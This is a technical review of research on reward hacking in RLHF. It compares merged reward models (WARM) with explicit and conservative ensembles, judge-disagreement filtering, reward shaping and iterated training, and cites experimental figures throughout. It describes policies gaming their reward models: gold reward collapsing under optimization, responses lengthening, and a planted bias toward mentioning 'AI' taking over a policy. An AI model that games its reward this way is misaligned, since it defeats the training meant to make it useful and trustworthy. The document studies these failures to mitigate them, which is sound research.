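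In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report that more preference data reduces the influence of pretraining but may not remove it. They trained reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings, then had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual freedom and achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships.

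With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed only early in training. With about 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared, but reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. An ensemble built from one of these language models would share that model's leanings. But a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that disagree about love and freedom may have different values, and penalizing that disagreement would not necessarily correct an error.

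Plain averaging also cannot merge these models because their weights differ in shape. Eisenstein and colleagues' five pretrained T5 models have weights of matching shapes, but their hidden units would be in unrelated orders.

Aligning the networks before averaging them could help. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) rearranged the hidden units of separately pretrained language models before averaging them. This lowered the loss barrier between the models compared with plain averaging but did not remove it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also used other transformations that leave a network's output unchanged. Its method reduced the barrier to zero for small image models and can align networks of different widths. Neither paper shows that separately pretrained reward models would still score an optimized policy's responses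 sensibly after merging.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, take a different approach. Most alignment methods try to make the two networks' hidden units match. Ito and colleagues instead reorder one network's units so that each network's weights have as little effect as possible on the other's internal signals. Both computations can then run inside the merged network without interfering. In the ideal case, averaging two networks with L layers and no bias terms gives

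merged output = (output of network 1 + output of network 2) / 2^L

With five layers, the merged network's output is one-sixteenth of the mean of the two networks' outputs, which rescaling can correct. Earlier work needed extremely wide networks to get this relationship to the mean, and the reordering reduces the width required. In tests on small image classifiers, the merged network's predictions were close to those of an ensemble that averages logits.

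If this worked for reward models, developers could merge members that were pretrained separately and might gain some of the benefit of averaging more diverse scores. But merging would not suppress errors specific to one training run any more than averaging the scores does. In the simplified two-layer network described earlier, features that only some members learn lose more weight than features they all learn. Here, each network's whole output shrinks by the same factor, so one network's error has the same relative weight as it does in the mean of the outputs.

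### Dropping responses on which judges disagree

More recently, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used disagreement to decide which responses a policy should learn from. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. The reward came from language models that judged each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. These judges came from different companies and can't be merged by averaging their weights, so the experiment tested disagreement where only an explicit ensemble is possible.

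The training algorithm generated eight responses to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. When two judges' ratings on a five-point scale differed by more than a threshold, the researchers replaced the response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses in its group, so the response had no effect on the policy. For the medical questions, the threshold was 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points.

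Dropping a response has a different effect from penalizing it. Suppose that two judges rate three responses identically, at 4, 3 and 2, but give a fourth response ratings of 5 and 2:

| Method | Reward for the fourth response | Group average | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | 3.13 | Reinforces it |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.38 | 2.84 | Discourages it |
| Dropping | 3 | 3 | None |

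Dropping a disputed response is therefore less risky than penalizing it if the response is good, but dropping does not move the policy away from a bad response.

Liu and colleagues tested the medical policies on the English part of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. The policy scored 0.257 before training. After training on one judge, it scored 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The results with two judges were:

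| Judges and reward | All responses | Disputed responses dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

The confidence-weighted reward uses the probabilities that each judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5. Each judge's expected rating gets the weight 1/(1 + variance), so a judge that spreads its probability over several ratings counts for less. Neither combination beat the best single judge until the researchers dropped disputed responses, so the judges' disagreement provided information that the average lacked.

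However, the gain did not hold at every threshold. On a 1,000-prompt subset, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without dropping and 0.330 when a threshold of 30% removed about 5% of responses. With a threshold of 35%, which removed only 2%, the score fell to 0.273. Dropping 2% of responses seems unlikely to do that much harm, so some of these differences may reflect chance variation between training runs. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench would not capture this variation because they come from resampling the test prompts. For the other pair, the researchers chose the threshold on half of the prompts and obtained a similar score, 0.362, on the other half.

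Dropping disputed responses also did not always help. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, dropping them while using the plain mean of whole-number ratings gave only 0.295, well below either judge alone. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the whole reward and DeepSeek was used only to identify disputed responses, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 from GPT-4o-mini alone. Most of the improvement to 0.364 therefore depended on combining the filter with the confidence-weighted reward.

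GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the HealthBench grader, so Liu and colleagues regraded the same responses with another company's model. The best ensemble still came first, at 0.355, compared with 0.332 for DeepSeek alone, but the Gemini and DeepSeek ensemble fell to 0.322. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not significant.

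The disagreements were largely one-sided. In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the filter removed about 25% of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those removed. In one example, the rubric required a response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued the opposite, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Much of the signal was therefore one judge's failure to enforce the rubric. Five reward models that differ only in their seeds would be less likely to show such a consistent difference.

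The judges still shared at least one bias. Before training, the policy's responses averaged 1,610 characters on the HealthBench subset. After training on any one of four judges, the average was between 3,016 and 4,742. If both judges in a pair favor long responses, the filter will not remove those responses. It can also remove the wrong responses, for example when only one judge detects a safety problem.

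Developers can also keep several judges out of training and use them to check the result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on one judge at a time and tested them with a separate panel. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and leveled off. A stronger training judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Before training, that judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, compared with 76–82% for GPT-4o-mini. A developer who trains a policy on a merged reward model could likewise use the original reward models for occasional checks, but they would be a much less independent check than a panel of other judges because the merged model is made from them.

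## The original test of weight-averaged reward models

In the first experiments on merged reward models, policies optimized against a merged model did better than policies optimized against a single reward model or an ensemble that averaged the rewards from two models. The advantage was clear in reinforcement learning, although the merged model was barely more accurate than the ensemble on fixed data. The experiments did not include an ensemble that penalizes disagreement.

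Ramé and colleagues published the method in January 2024 as WARM, short for weight averaged reward models. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning stage based partly on an improved version of WARM, with averaged reward models trained on human feedback. That stage also used feedback from running code and known answers to math problems, so Gemma 3's performance is weak evidence that averaging reward models helps.

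### The recipe

The task was to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 had written the training summaries, and a Google language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each pair. It reasoned step by step and compared the summaries in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. According to slides by Ramé and colleagues, PaLM-L had 340 billion parameters, each reward model had 1 billion and each policy had 8 billion.

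Ramé and colleagues made the merged model as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the preferred summaries for 12,000 steps and also kept the versions from steps 8,000 and 10,000.
2. They trained a linear head separately, before any full fine-tuning, and gave every reward model this same head.
3. They trained ten reward models for 10,000 steps each. The runs differed in the order of the data, the starting version from step 1, the learning rate (0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001) and the rate of dropout (5% or 10%).
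4. They ranked the ten by accuracy on a test set of unfamiliar summaries and took a plain average of the parameters of the best M.

The shared head helps keep the models similar enough to merge, because it stops the rest of the network from changing much during fine-tuning. In the slides, Ramé and colleagues report that merging consistently matched or beat averaging the predictions, except when they skipped training the head separately.

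To save compute, they also tried averaging versions of one reward model saved at different points in a single training run. This gave lower accuracy because early versions were less accurate and late ones were too similar for averaging to help much. The full method therefore needs M separate training runs.

The test set in step 4 contained 92,000 pairs of summaries written by several 8-billion-parameter policies, some of which had already gone through reinforcement learning. The ranking therefore used labeled examples of the kind of text that an optimized policy produces. Many developers would lack such labels and have to rank their models on data closer to the training data. That may not help much, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on such data can give very different rewards when used to optimize a policy. The ranking doesn't bias the comparison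 between merging and prediction averaging, though, because the two-member ensemble and the single-model baselines used the same two top-ranked models.

Ranking the models also made only a modest difference to accuracy. Ramé and colleagues added models to the average from best to worst, from worst to best and in random orders, and the accuracies all lay between roughly 75% and 77%.

### Accuracy on fixed data

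Ramé and colleagues compared merging with prediction averaging by combining two reward models in proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other. They measured how often each combination gave the better summary the higher score. They repeated this for pairs that differed in data order, learning rate or starting version, and for two versions from a single training run.

The merged models' accuracies were at least the weighted average of the two originals' accuracies, so the reward models were linearly connected. The merged models also closely matched the ensembles, as the Taylor argument predicts. But all the accuracies, including those of the single models, fell between about 75.8% and 76.5%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 80.1% on the same test set, a much larger improvement than combining small models gave.

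The conference version of the paper adds a test on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless conversations, where reward models were again linearly connected. Ramé and colleagues also merged a model trained only on helpfulness with one trained only on harmlessness, and the merged model captured both criteria. Merging can therefore combine reward models that learned different goals, but the merged model's single score doesn't show when those goals conflict.

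The most distinctive fixed-data experiment tested how merging handles wrong labels. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, trained pairs of reward models on the altered data, and compared merging their weights with averaging their predictions. The table shows one pair. Each range covers the single models, the merged models and the ensembles.

| Comparisons tested | Approximate range of accuracy | Merged model compared with the ensemble |
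|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45–49% | Lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4–90.2% | Slightly lower |
| New pairs like the training data | 76.6–77.8% | Similar or slightly higher |
| Unfamiliar summaries | 70.8–71.6% | Higher |

Accuracy in the first row measures agreement with wrong labels, so lower is better. The merged model had memorized fewer of the wrong labels, and its advantage over the ensemble grew as the data became less like the training set. The p² argument in the simplified two-layer network was meant to explain this result.

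Ramé and colleagues overstate the result when they call the merged model "far better" on unfamiliar summaries. The gap was at most about one percentage point in this example, and it never exceeded roughly two points across all the pairs of reward models they tested. The larger gaps, of up to about six points, were on the swapped training labels.

Merging also left most of the memorization in place. A reward model that is right about 77% of the time on new pairs would agree with a swapped label only about 23% of the time if it had memorized nothing. These models agreed with nearly half of the swapped labels, roughly 25 points more, and merging removed at most about four of those points. One likely reason is that both models trained on the same wrong labels and memorized many of the same ones.

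### Best-of-n sampling

Ramé and colleagues next used the reward models to choose among summaries. A PaLM-based policy generated up to eight summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and a T5-based policy generated up to 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts. The 8-billion-parameter reward model described above supplied the gold reward, which the paper calls the control reward.

The merged model did better than the two-member ensemble and both single models when M was 2, and better still when M was 6. The last column below shows the approximate largest advantage of the six-model merge over the top-ranked single model.

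| Policy | Training labels | Range of gold reward as n increased | Largest advantage of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, n up to 8 | Original | 4.0–5.8 | 0.14 |
| PaLM, n up to 8 | 25% swapped | 3.0–5.0 | 0.25 |
| T5, n up to 1,000 | Original | 3–7 | 0.35 |
| T5, n up to 1,000 | 25% swapped | 3.0–6.5 | 0.6 |

With the original labels, merging six models contributed a little under a tenth of the total gain from best-of-n sampling. With swapped labels, it contributed more, up to about a sixth. The single-model baseline was not always the best model available. With T5 and the original labels, the second-ranked reward model chose better summaries than the first.

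PaLM-L also compared the T5 summaries directly. It preferred the merged model's choices to randomly selected summaries up to 92.5% of the time. None of the other reward models beat the merge of six, but the results were fairly close. With the original labels, the other models won about 38% to 50% of the comparisons.

These results show how well the reward models choose summaries, but they don't show whether the models resist reward hacking, because the selected summaries kept improving as n increased. The usual formula gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, compared with 8.4 in the largest test by Coste and colleagues.

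In another version of the test, the gold reward model labeled the training data, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Merging still did better with the T5 policy, but its advantage was at most about 0.13, compared with 0.35 when PaLM-L supplied the labels. Ramé and colleagues observed that changing the labels changed how much the reward models differed from each other. The benefit of merging therefore depends on where the labels come from, and may be smaller in setups like the one Coste and colleagues used.

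### Reinforcement learning

Reward hacking appeared when Ramé and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning. They used a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, with the KL penalty strength β at 0.003 for the original labels and 0.01 for the swapped ones. The gold reward rose at first and later collapsed.

With the original labels, gold reward started to decline early for policies trained on a single reward model or on the average of two models' scores. Merging the same two models gave a higher gold reward than averaging their scores, and merging six raised it further. Merging ten delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. The order was similar with swapped labels, where the experiment included merges of two and six models.

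Ramé and colleagues suspect that the peak stopped rising because the seventh to tenth models were less accurate than the first six. Shared errors would have the same effect, because adding models does not reduce them.

Merging could delay collapse without improving the reward model. If it shrinks the gaps between scores, the KL penalty becomes relatively stronger and the policy moves more slowly. Ramé and colleagues therefore plotted gold reward against KL divergence as well as training steps. The merged models were still ahead at the same KL, so slower movement can't be the whole explanation.

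They also trained policies with the KL penalty β set to 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. The merge of six reward models did better than the best single model over a wide range of KL, and it worked best at a lower β. A policy can therefore move further from its starting point before the merged reward becomes unreliable. Coste and colleagues likewise found that explicit ensembles needed a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model.

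The best-known result comes from using PaLM-L to compare summaries from two policies. Each win rate below is the share of comparisons in which PaLM-L preferred the first policy's summary.

| First policy | Second policy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a single reward model | Starting policy | 98.5% |
| Trained on a merge of six, 3,500 steps | Starting policy | 99.8% |
| Trained on a merge of six, 3,500 steps | Trained on the top-ranked single model, 3,000 steps | 79.4% |

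A win rate of 79.4% is a large improvement over a single reward model, but it compares six reward models with one, so it can't show whether merging the six is better than keeping them separate. No other policy, including the one trained on the two-member ensemble, beat the policy trained on the merge of six.

According to the slides by Ramé and colleagues, 3,500 steps was the best stopping point by the gold reward. A developer without a gold reward would have to guess when to stop. Merging makes this guess less risky because the gold reward starts to decline later.

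Both judges were closely linked to the training data. PaLM-L had labeled all of it, and in a reply to a reader, Ramé and colleagues confirmed that the gold reward model had trained on the same dataset as the merged models. The gold model was larger and was pretrained separately, which helps explain why it could detect reward hacking at all. But if PaLM-L overrated long summaries, for example, the reward models would learn to overrate them too, and neither judge would count this as an error. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments would have been ideal and say they used AI labels because those were cheaper.

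### The missing comparison with conservative ensembles

The explicit ensemble had only two members in every optimization experiment, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to the computation it requires. Comparing it with a merge of six or ten models therefore mixes the effect of merging with the effect of using more models. The comparison is still useful to a developer limited mainly by the computation needed to score responses, since a merge of ten takes half as much computation to run as an ensemble of two. It is much weaker evidence about which method makes better use of the same reward models.

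In the like-for-like comparison, merging two models worked better than averaging the scores of the same two. This is surprising because the two methods were almost equally accurate on fixed data. They may differ mainly on unusual responses, which are rare in a test set but which optimization pushes a policy to produce. Ramé and colleagues also argue that a merged model's score changes more smoothly as the response changes, which makes it easier to optimize with reinforcement learning. They support this with theory from other work and did not measure smoothness directly.

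Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the main results with the original labels all depend on the same two reward models. But merging also beat the mean with swapped labels, in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent result, but it would be more convincing if it held for several pairs of models in each setting.

The ensemble used only the mean of its members' rewards, which is not a conservative rule, and this leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Although the experiments show that a merged model can beat an ensemble that ignores disagreement, they don't test whether it can replace one that uses disagreement.

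Testing a conservative rule would have required another policy run, but no more reward models. With two members, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation are the same number:

(r₁ + r₂)/2 − |r₁ − r₂|/2 = the lower of r₁ and r₂

If the two scores are 5 and 1, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2, and the conservative reward is 1. Ramé and colleagues already had both scores for every response in the ensemble runs, but they would have needed to center the scores first because they trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

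The comparison would have been most informative with swapped labels. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the labels, the same share that Coste and colleagues flipped in the experiments where penalizing variance had its clearest advantage over the mean. Merging also had its largest best-of-n advantage with swapped labels. Both methods may therefore help with run-specific errors caused by random label noise, but this experiment can't show which helps more.

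### Limitations that the paper acknowledges

Ramé and colleagues concede that explicit ensembles have two advantages that a merged model lacks. An ensemble can combine models with different architectures and pretraining, and it can include its members' disagreement in the reward, both to estimate uncertainty and to limit how far the policy drifts.

Their reply to the second point is that averaging the members' scores often works about as well as rules that include uncertainty. They cite Eisenstein and colleagues, whose results mostly support this. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) also supports it, finding that subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean performed about as well as using the mean alone.

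The reply is reasonable for many settings, but it doesn't justify dismissing disagreement. The PPO results of Coste and colleagues are a clear exception, and they come from the noisy-label setting that WARM is partly designed for. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their most robust ensembles were those with separately pretrained members, which also supports the other concession.

The last major limitation is bias shared by all the reward models, such as a reliance on summary length. Ramé and colleagues suggest that removing it may require other methods, such as retraining the last layer or training models to rely on features that stay predictive across different conditions.

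More recent evidence suggests that this problem is common. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models trained on two datasets of human preferences. They measured counterfactual memorization, which is how much training on an example improves a model's performance on that example. The reward models had memorized shortcuts specific to each dataset, such as which language model wrote a response. On new pairs of responses, they relied too heavily on simple signs of quality, such as length and compliance with the request.

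The swapped-label experiment doesn't test how merging handles such shortcuts, because its wrong labels were random. Human mistakes are often less random. Ramé and colleagues describe labelers who fall back on length, bullet points or politeness when they are tired or the task is hard.

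## Later comparisons of merged and explicit ensembles

Since WARM, other researchers have compared merged reward models with explicit ensembles, including ensembles that lower the reward where members disagree. The results conflict: merging did about as well as penalizing disagreement in one paper, but worse than every explicit ensemble in another by largely the same researchers. Most of these papers promote a different method, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of either merging or ensembles. One experiment gave a clearer result. When every reward model could learn the same bias, merging did nothing to stop it.

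### Combining reward models from successive rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, were not promoting any of the methods they compared, although Kirk had also worked on the ensemble paper by Coste and colleagues. They studied RLHF in several rounds. A policy drifts away from the responses that its reward model saw in training, so developers often collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train again. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

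1. The current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts.
2. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, the same one that Coste and colleagues used, labeled the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new reward model, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, on those labels.
4. They combined it with the reward models from earlier rounds and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against the result for 6,000 PPO steps.

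By the fourth round, Wolf and colleagues had four reward models to combine. They tried taking the mean or the minimum of the models' rewards, averaging the models' weights, and using the latest model alone. They usually ran eight random seeds, more than most papers in this area. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policies moved far from the reference policy. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats.

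With the 70-million-parameter reward models, all the methods performed about equally up to a KL of roughly 50 nats. Merging and the mean differed noticeably only at moderate KL, and neither clearly beat the latest model alone. Because the researchers compared gold rewards at equal KL, these similarities don't depend on how fast each policy moved. All the methods did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so most of the improvement came from collecting new comparisons.

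Training one reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked better than combining separate models. It requires more training each time, but the single model takes little compute to run. A developer with several batches of data may therefore do better to pool the data than to merge the models.

Members of an ordinary reward ensemble usually train on the same data, but here only the newest member had trained on responses from the current policy. Suppose the policy has started to repeat itself, and only the newest of four reward models has learned to penalize repetition. The mean keeps 25% of that penalty. In the simplified two-layer network described earlier, merging would keep about 6%. The minimum keeps all of it if the newest model gives the lowest score. Adding out-of-date members can therefore make the reward worse, which may be why neither the mean nor merging improved on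 the newest model.

Larger reward models helped the explicit ensembles. Those that used the mean or minimum reward gained the most from the increase to 160 million parameters, and by the fourth round they came close to the model trained on all the data. Wolf and colleagues draw this conclusion only about explicit ensembles, so it is unclear whether merging would gain as much. Even 160 million parameters is small for a reward model, and the trend might not continue at larger sizes.

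### Merging beside conservative ensembles

The original WARM experiments did not compare merging with an ensemble that penalizes disagreement. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, ran both as baselines for their own method, EPPO. EPPO penalizes changes in how much the policy's final layer shrinks the signal passing through it, because they found that large increases in this shrinkage accompany reward hacking.

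They trained policies based on Llama 3 8B, using either explicit ensembles of five reward models or a merge of six to provide the reward. GPT-4 then compared each policy's responses with those of the EPPO policy, judging every pair in both orders. No test compared a merged model directly with an ensemble, but their results against EPPO rank them indirectly. The table shows each baseline's score in percent, calculated from the published win, tie and loss rates with a tie counting as half a win. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts and the TL;DR summaries resemble the training data, while AlpacaFarm is a separate set of general instructions.

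| Reward | Helpful | Harmless | AlpacaFarm | TL;DR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 15.5 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 19.3 |
| Single reward model, KL penalty | 26.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 32.1 |
| Mean of five | 22.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 27.1 |
| Minimum of five | 33.5 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Mean of five − λ × variance | 25.5 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 31.9 |
| Merge of six | 27.5 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 32.4 |

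Merging beat the mean on all four test sets, as it had in Ramé and colleagues' experiments. It matched the two conservative rules on average, though the order changed between test sets. The minimum was six points ahead of merging on the helpfulness prompts and nine points behind on the summaries. If this result held up, a developer could get about as much protection from one merged model as from penalizing disagreement among five, with a fifth of the computation for scoring.

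But a single reward model with a KL penalty did equally well on average. The policies trained on several reward models did not have this penalty, which the paper treats as a separate method. Coste and colleagues had found that conservative ensembles still need a small KL penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether merging would still do as well as the ensembles if both had the penalty.

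Miao and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They tried eight strengths for their own penalty and five for the KL penalty, but only three values of λ for the variance penalty (0.5, 0.1 and 0.01). For merging, they averaged six models, as WARM recommends, but left out other parts of the recipe, such as giving every model the same trained head and choosing the best of ten. The merged model also combined one more model than the ensembles did.

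In a separate check, the researchers used another model's internal representations to look for responses typical of reward hacking. The three ensembles and the merged model all led to fewer such responses than a single reward model did, but none eliminated them.

### A different ranking from the same group

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which shares five of the previous paper's six authors, makes a similar comparison and reaches a different result. It promotes InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a small set of internal features and tries to discard whatever doesn't help predict preferences. The baselines again included the three kinds of explicit ensemble and a merged model, this time with four language models.

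The next table uses the same calculation, but the opponent is the policy trained on InfoRM. Each number is the average over four test sets: Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, AlpacaFarm, and the PKU-SafeRLHF safety prompts.

| Reward | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 25 | 19 | 19 | 28 |
| Single reward model, KL penalty | 37 | 35 | 42 | 39 |
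| Mean | 32 | 40 | 39 | 34 |
| Minimum | 36 | 32 | 34 | 36 |
| Mean − λ × variance | 34 | 35 | 35 | 33 |
| Merged | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

Merging came last among the four ways of combining reward models in all 16 pairings of language model and test set, and in three of them it did worse than a single reward model. On average, it improved on a single reward model by a little under half as much as taking the mean of the reward models' scores did.

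The mean also discards disagreement, yet it beat merging everywhere and was the best of the four methods for Mistral and Qwen, so losing the disagreement signal is not a good explanation for merging's weaker results. The merged model seems to have been a poor substitute for the mean, unlike in the WARM experiments.

One possible cause is that the members did not share a head. If each member starts with its own random head, and the head changes little in training, the member learns mainly by adjusting its features to suit that head. Merging M such models scales each member's adjustment by 1/M and its head by 1/M, so what that member learned contributes only 1/M² as much to the score. Summed over the M members, the learned signal is 1/M as strong as it would be if their scores were averaged instead. With six members, the merged model would keep about a sixth of the learned signal.

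Heads do change during training, so the real loss would be smaller. Ramé and colleagues found that merging fell behind prediction averaging without a shared head. But Wolf and colleagues also initialized their heads at random, and their merged models performed about as well as the mean, so the head is only one possible explanation.

The two papers conflict most clearly on Llama 3 8B, which both tested on the helpfulness prompts, the harmlessness prompts and AlpacaFarm. Averaged over these three, merging was five points ahead of the mean in the energy-loss paper and more than five points behind it in the InfoRM paper. The papers used different opponents, and which policy scores higher can depend on the opponent. For example, a judge might penalize long answers only when the other answer is short. But a reversal this large also suggests that the results depend on details of training unrelated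 to merging. The published win rates don't include the spread across training runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

Merging did better when there was less reward hacking to prevent. Miao and colleagues repeated the InfoRM comparison with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts in training, because harmlessness prompts tend to produce more hacking. Averaged over the two kinds of prompt, the merged model and the explicit ensemble both scored 36.8, against 29.1 for a single reward model. The researchers used the best-performing of the three ensemble rules, which slightly favored the ensemble. A test with little reward hacking can therefore fail to show the difference between merging and an explicit ensemble.

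The KL penalty again did at least as well as combining reward models. A single reward model with the penalty averaged 38 across the main tests, compared with 36 for the mean of an ensemble. The single model scored higher on the safety prompts (49 to 32), while the ensemble mean scored higher on the other prompts (40 to 28). The penalty and the ensemble evidently prevent different problems, so it is unfortunate that neither paper combined them.

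### Smaller rewards as an alternative explanation

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also used a merged model as a baseline but did not include an explicit ensemble. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), leaves the reward model alone and changes the number passed to PPO. With r as the score of the policy's response and r_ref as the score of a reference response to the same prompt, the new reward is

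σ(r − r_ref)

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's response is better than the reference. It can't exceed 1, so the policy gains very little by raising an already high score.

They trained policies based on Gemma 2 2B for one pass through the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The win rates below are against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and adjust for response length. MT-Bench tests models on two-turn conversations.

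| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Single reward model | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Merged model | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Single reward model, rescaled | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Single reward model, PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Optimizing against a single reward model ruined the policy, and merging prevented this, which is the largest benefit of merging in any of these papers. But a method that needs much less compute did better (fourth row). It uses the lowest and highest rewards seen so far to rescale the single model's rewards to between about 0 and 1, which adds no information about which responses are good.

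Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards destabilize PPO because the critic, a network that predicts future reward, can't learn to predict them accurately. They also found that capping the reward or raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking. Merging might work partly in the same way, by shrinking the range of scores.

Smaller rewards can't fully explain the original WARM results, because merging still did better there at equal KL. But Fu and colleagues compared policies after equal amounts of training, so the benefit in the third row may come partly from the scale of the rewards. Scale alone doesn't predict success, though. When they subtracted the running mean from the rewards and divided by the running standard deviation, the win rate was only 0.03%. Testing an explicit ensemble with its scores rescaled to match the merged model's would have helped separate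 the effect of scale from that of merging.

### A bias that every member learns

The experiments described so far mostly measure reward hacking in general. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) instead introduced a specific bias into the preference data and tracked it through training. This lets us see how merging affects an error that all the members are likely to share.

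The bias was a habit of using the word "AI" whether or not it was relevant. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you," about half of its responses were helpful and safe but kept mentioning AI, and the rest were unhelpful or harmful but didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best and worst of each four to train the reward model.

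In 41% of these pairs, only the preferred response mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected response did. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so a preference for the word itself does not explain the imbalance. Human annotators working with the same kinds of responses produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1%. The labels were therefore correct about quality, but a reward model trained on them could not separate the word from what made the responses good.

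Hahm and colleagues tested several reward models on 1,000 pairs of responses that were nearly identical except for the word. These are the shares of pairs in which each model gave the higher score to the response with "AI":

| Reward model | Preferred the response with "AI" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 76.9% |
| Merged model | 96.8% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% |
| RRM | 62.6% |
| Four external reward models | 12.9–30.3% |

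RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected response comes from a different prompt, to break accidental links between style and preference. The external models had been trained on other data.

The merged model was the most biased of all, although the average size of its bias was almost the same as the ordinary reward model's. On average, the ordinary model scored responses with "AI" 0.61 points higher than their counterparts, and the merged model scored them 0.64 points higher. If the gaps between paired scores roughly follow a normal distribution, these averages and percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.83 for the ordinary model and 0.35 for the merged one. Merging seems to have left the bias intact but removed more than half of the other variation, so the bias decided the comparison more consistently.

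This fits the two-layer network, in which merging shrinks only the features that some members haven't learned. The shared bias then accounts for more of the remaining difference between two responses, so merging makes a model less sensitive to run-specific errors but also makes it repeat shared errors more consistently. However, this is an inference from one merged model and one ordinary model, and other differences in their training may have contributed.

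Hahm and colleagues then optimized policies with PPO. Before training, 19% of responses mentioned AI. With the ordinary reward model, this rose to practically 100%. The three alternatives gave these results:

| Reward model | Highest share of responses with "AI" | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | About 100% | Above 90% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |

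The bias grew much faster in the policy trained with the merged model than in those trained with InfoRM or RRM, but that policy also improved the most. InfoRM and RRM slowed the bias partly by slowing all learning, so the experiment doesn't show that they separate the bias from quality better than the merged model does. In best-of-n sampling with up to 16 responses, the bias and the win rate rose together in almost the same way for all three reward models.

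On the responses used in best-of-n sampling, the ordinary model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.89, compared with 2.11 for the merged model. Because the KL penalty was fixed at β = 0.001, merging made it nearly twice as strong relative to the spread of the rewards, but the bias still took over.

The experiment did not include an explicit ensemble, so it provides no direct evidence about whether measuring disagreement would have helped. An ensemble trained on these labels would probably not have done much better, because all its members would have been trained on the same pairs, 41% of which favored the word and almost none of which went against it.

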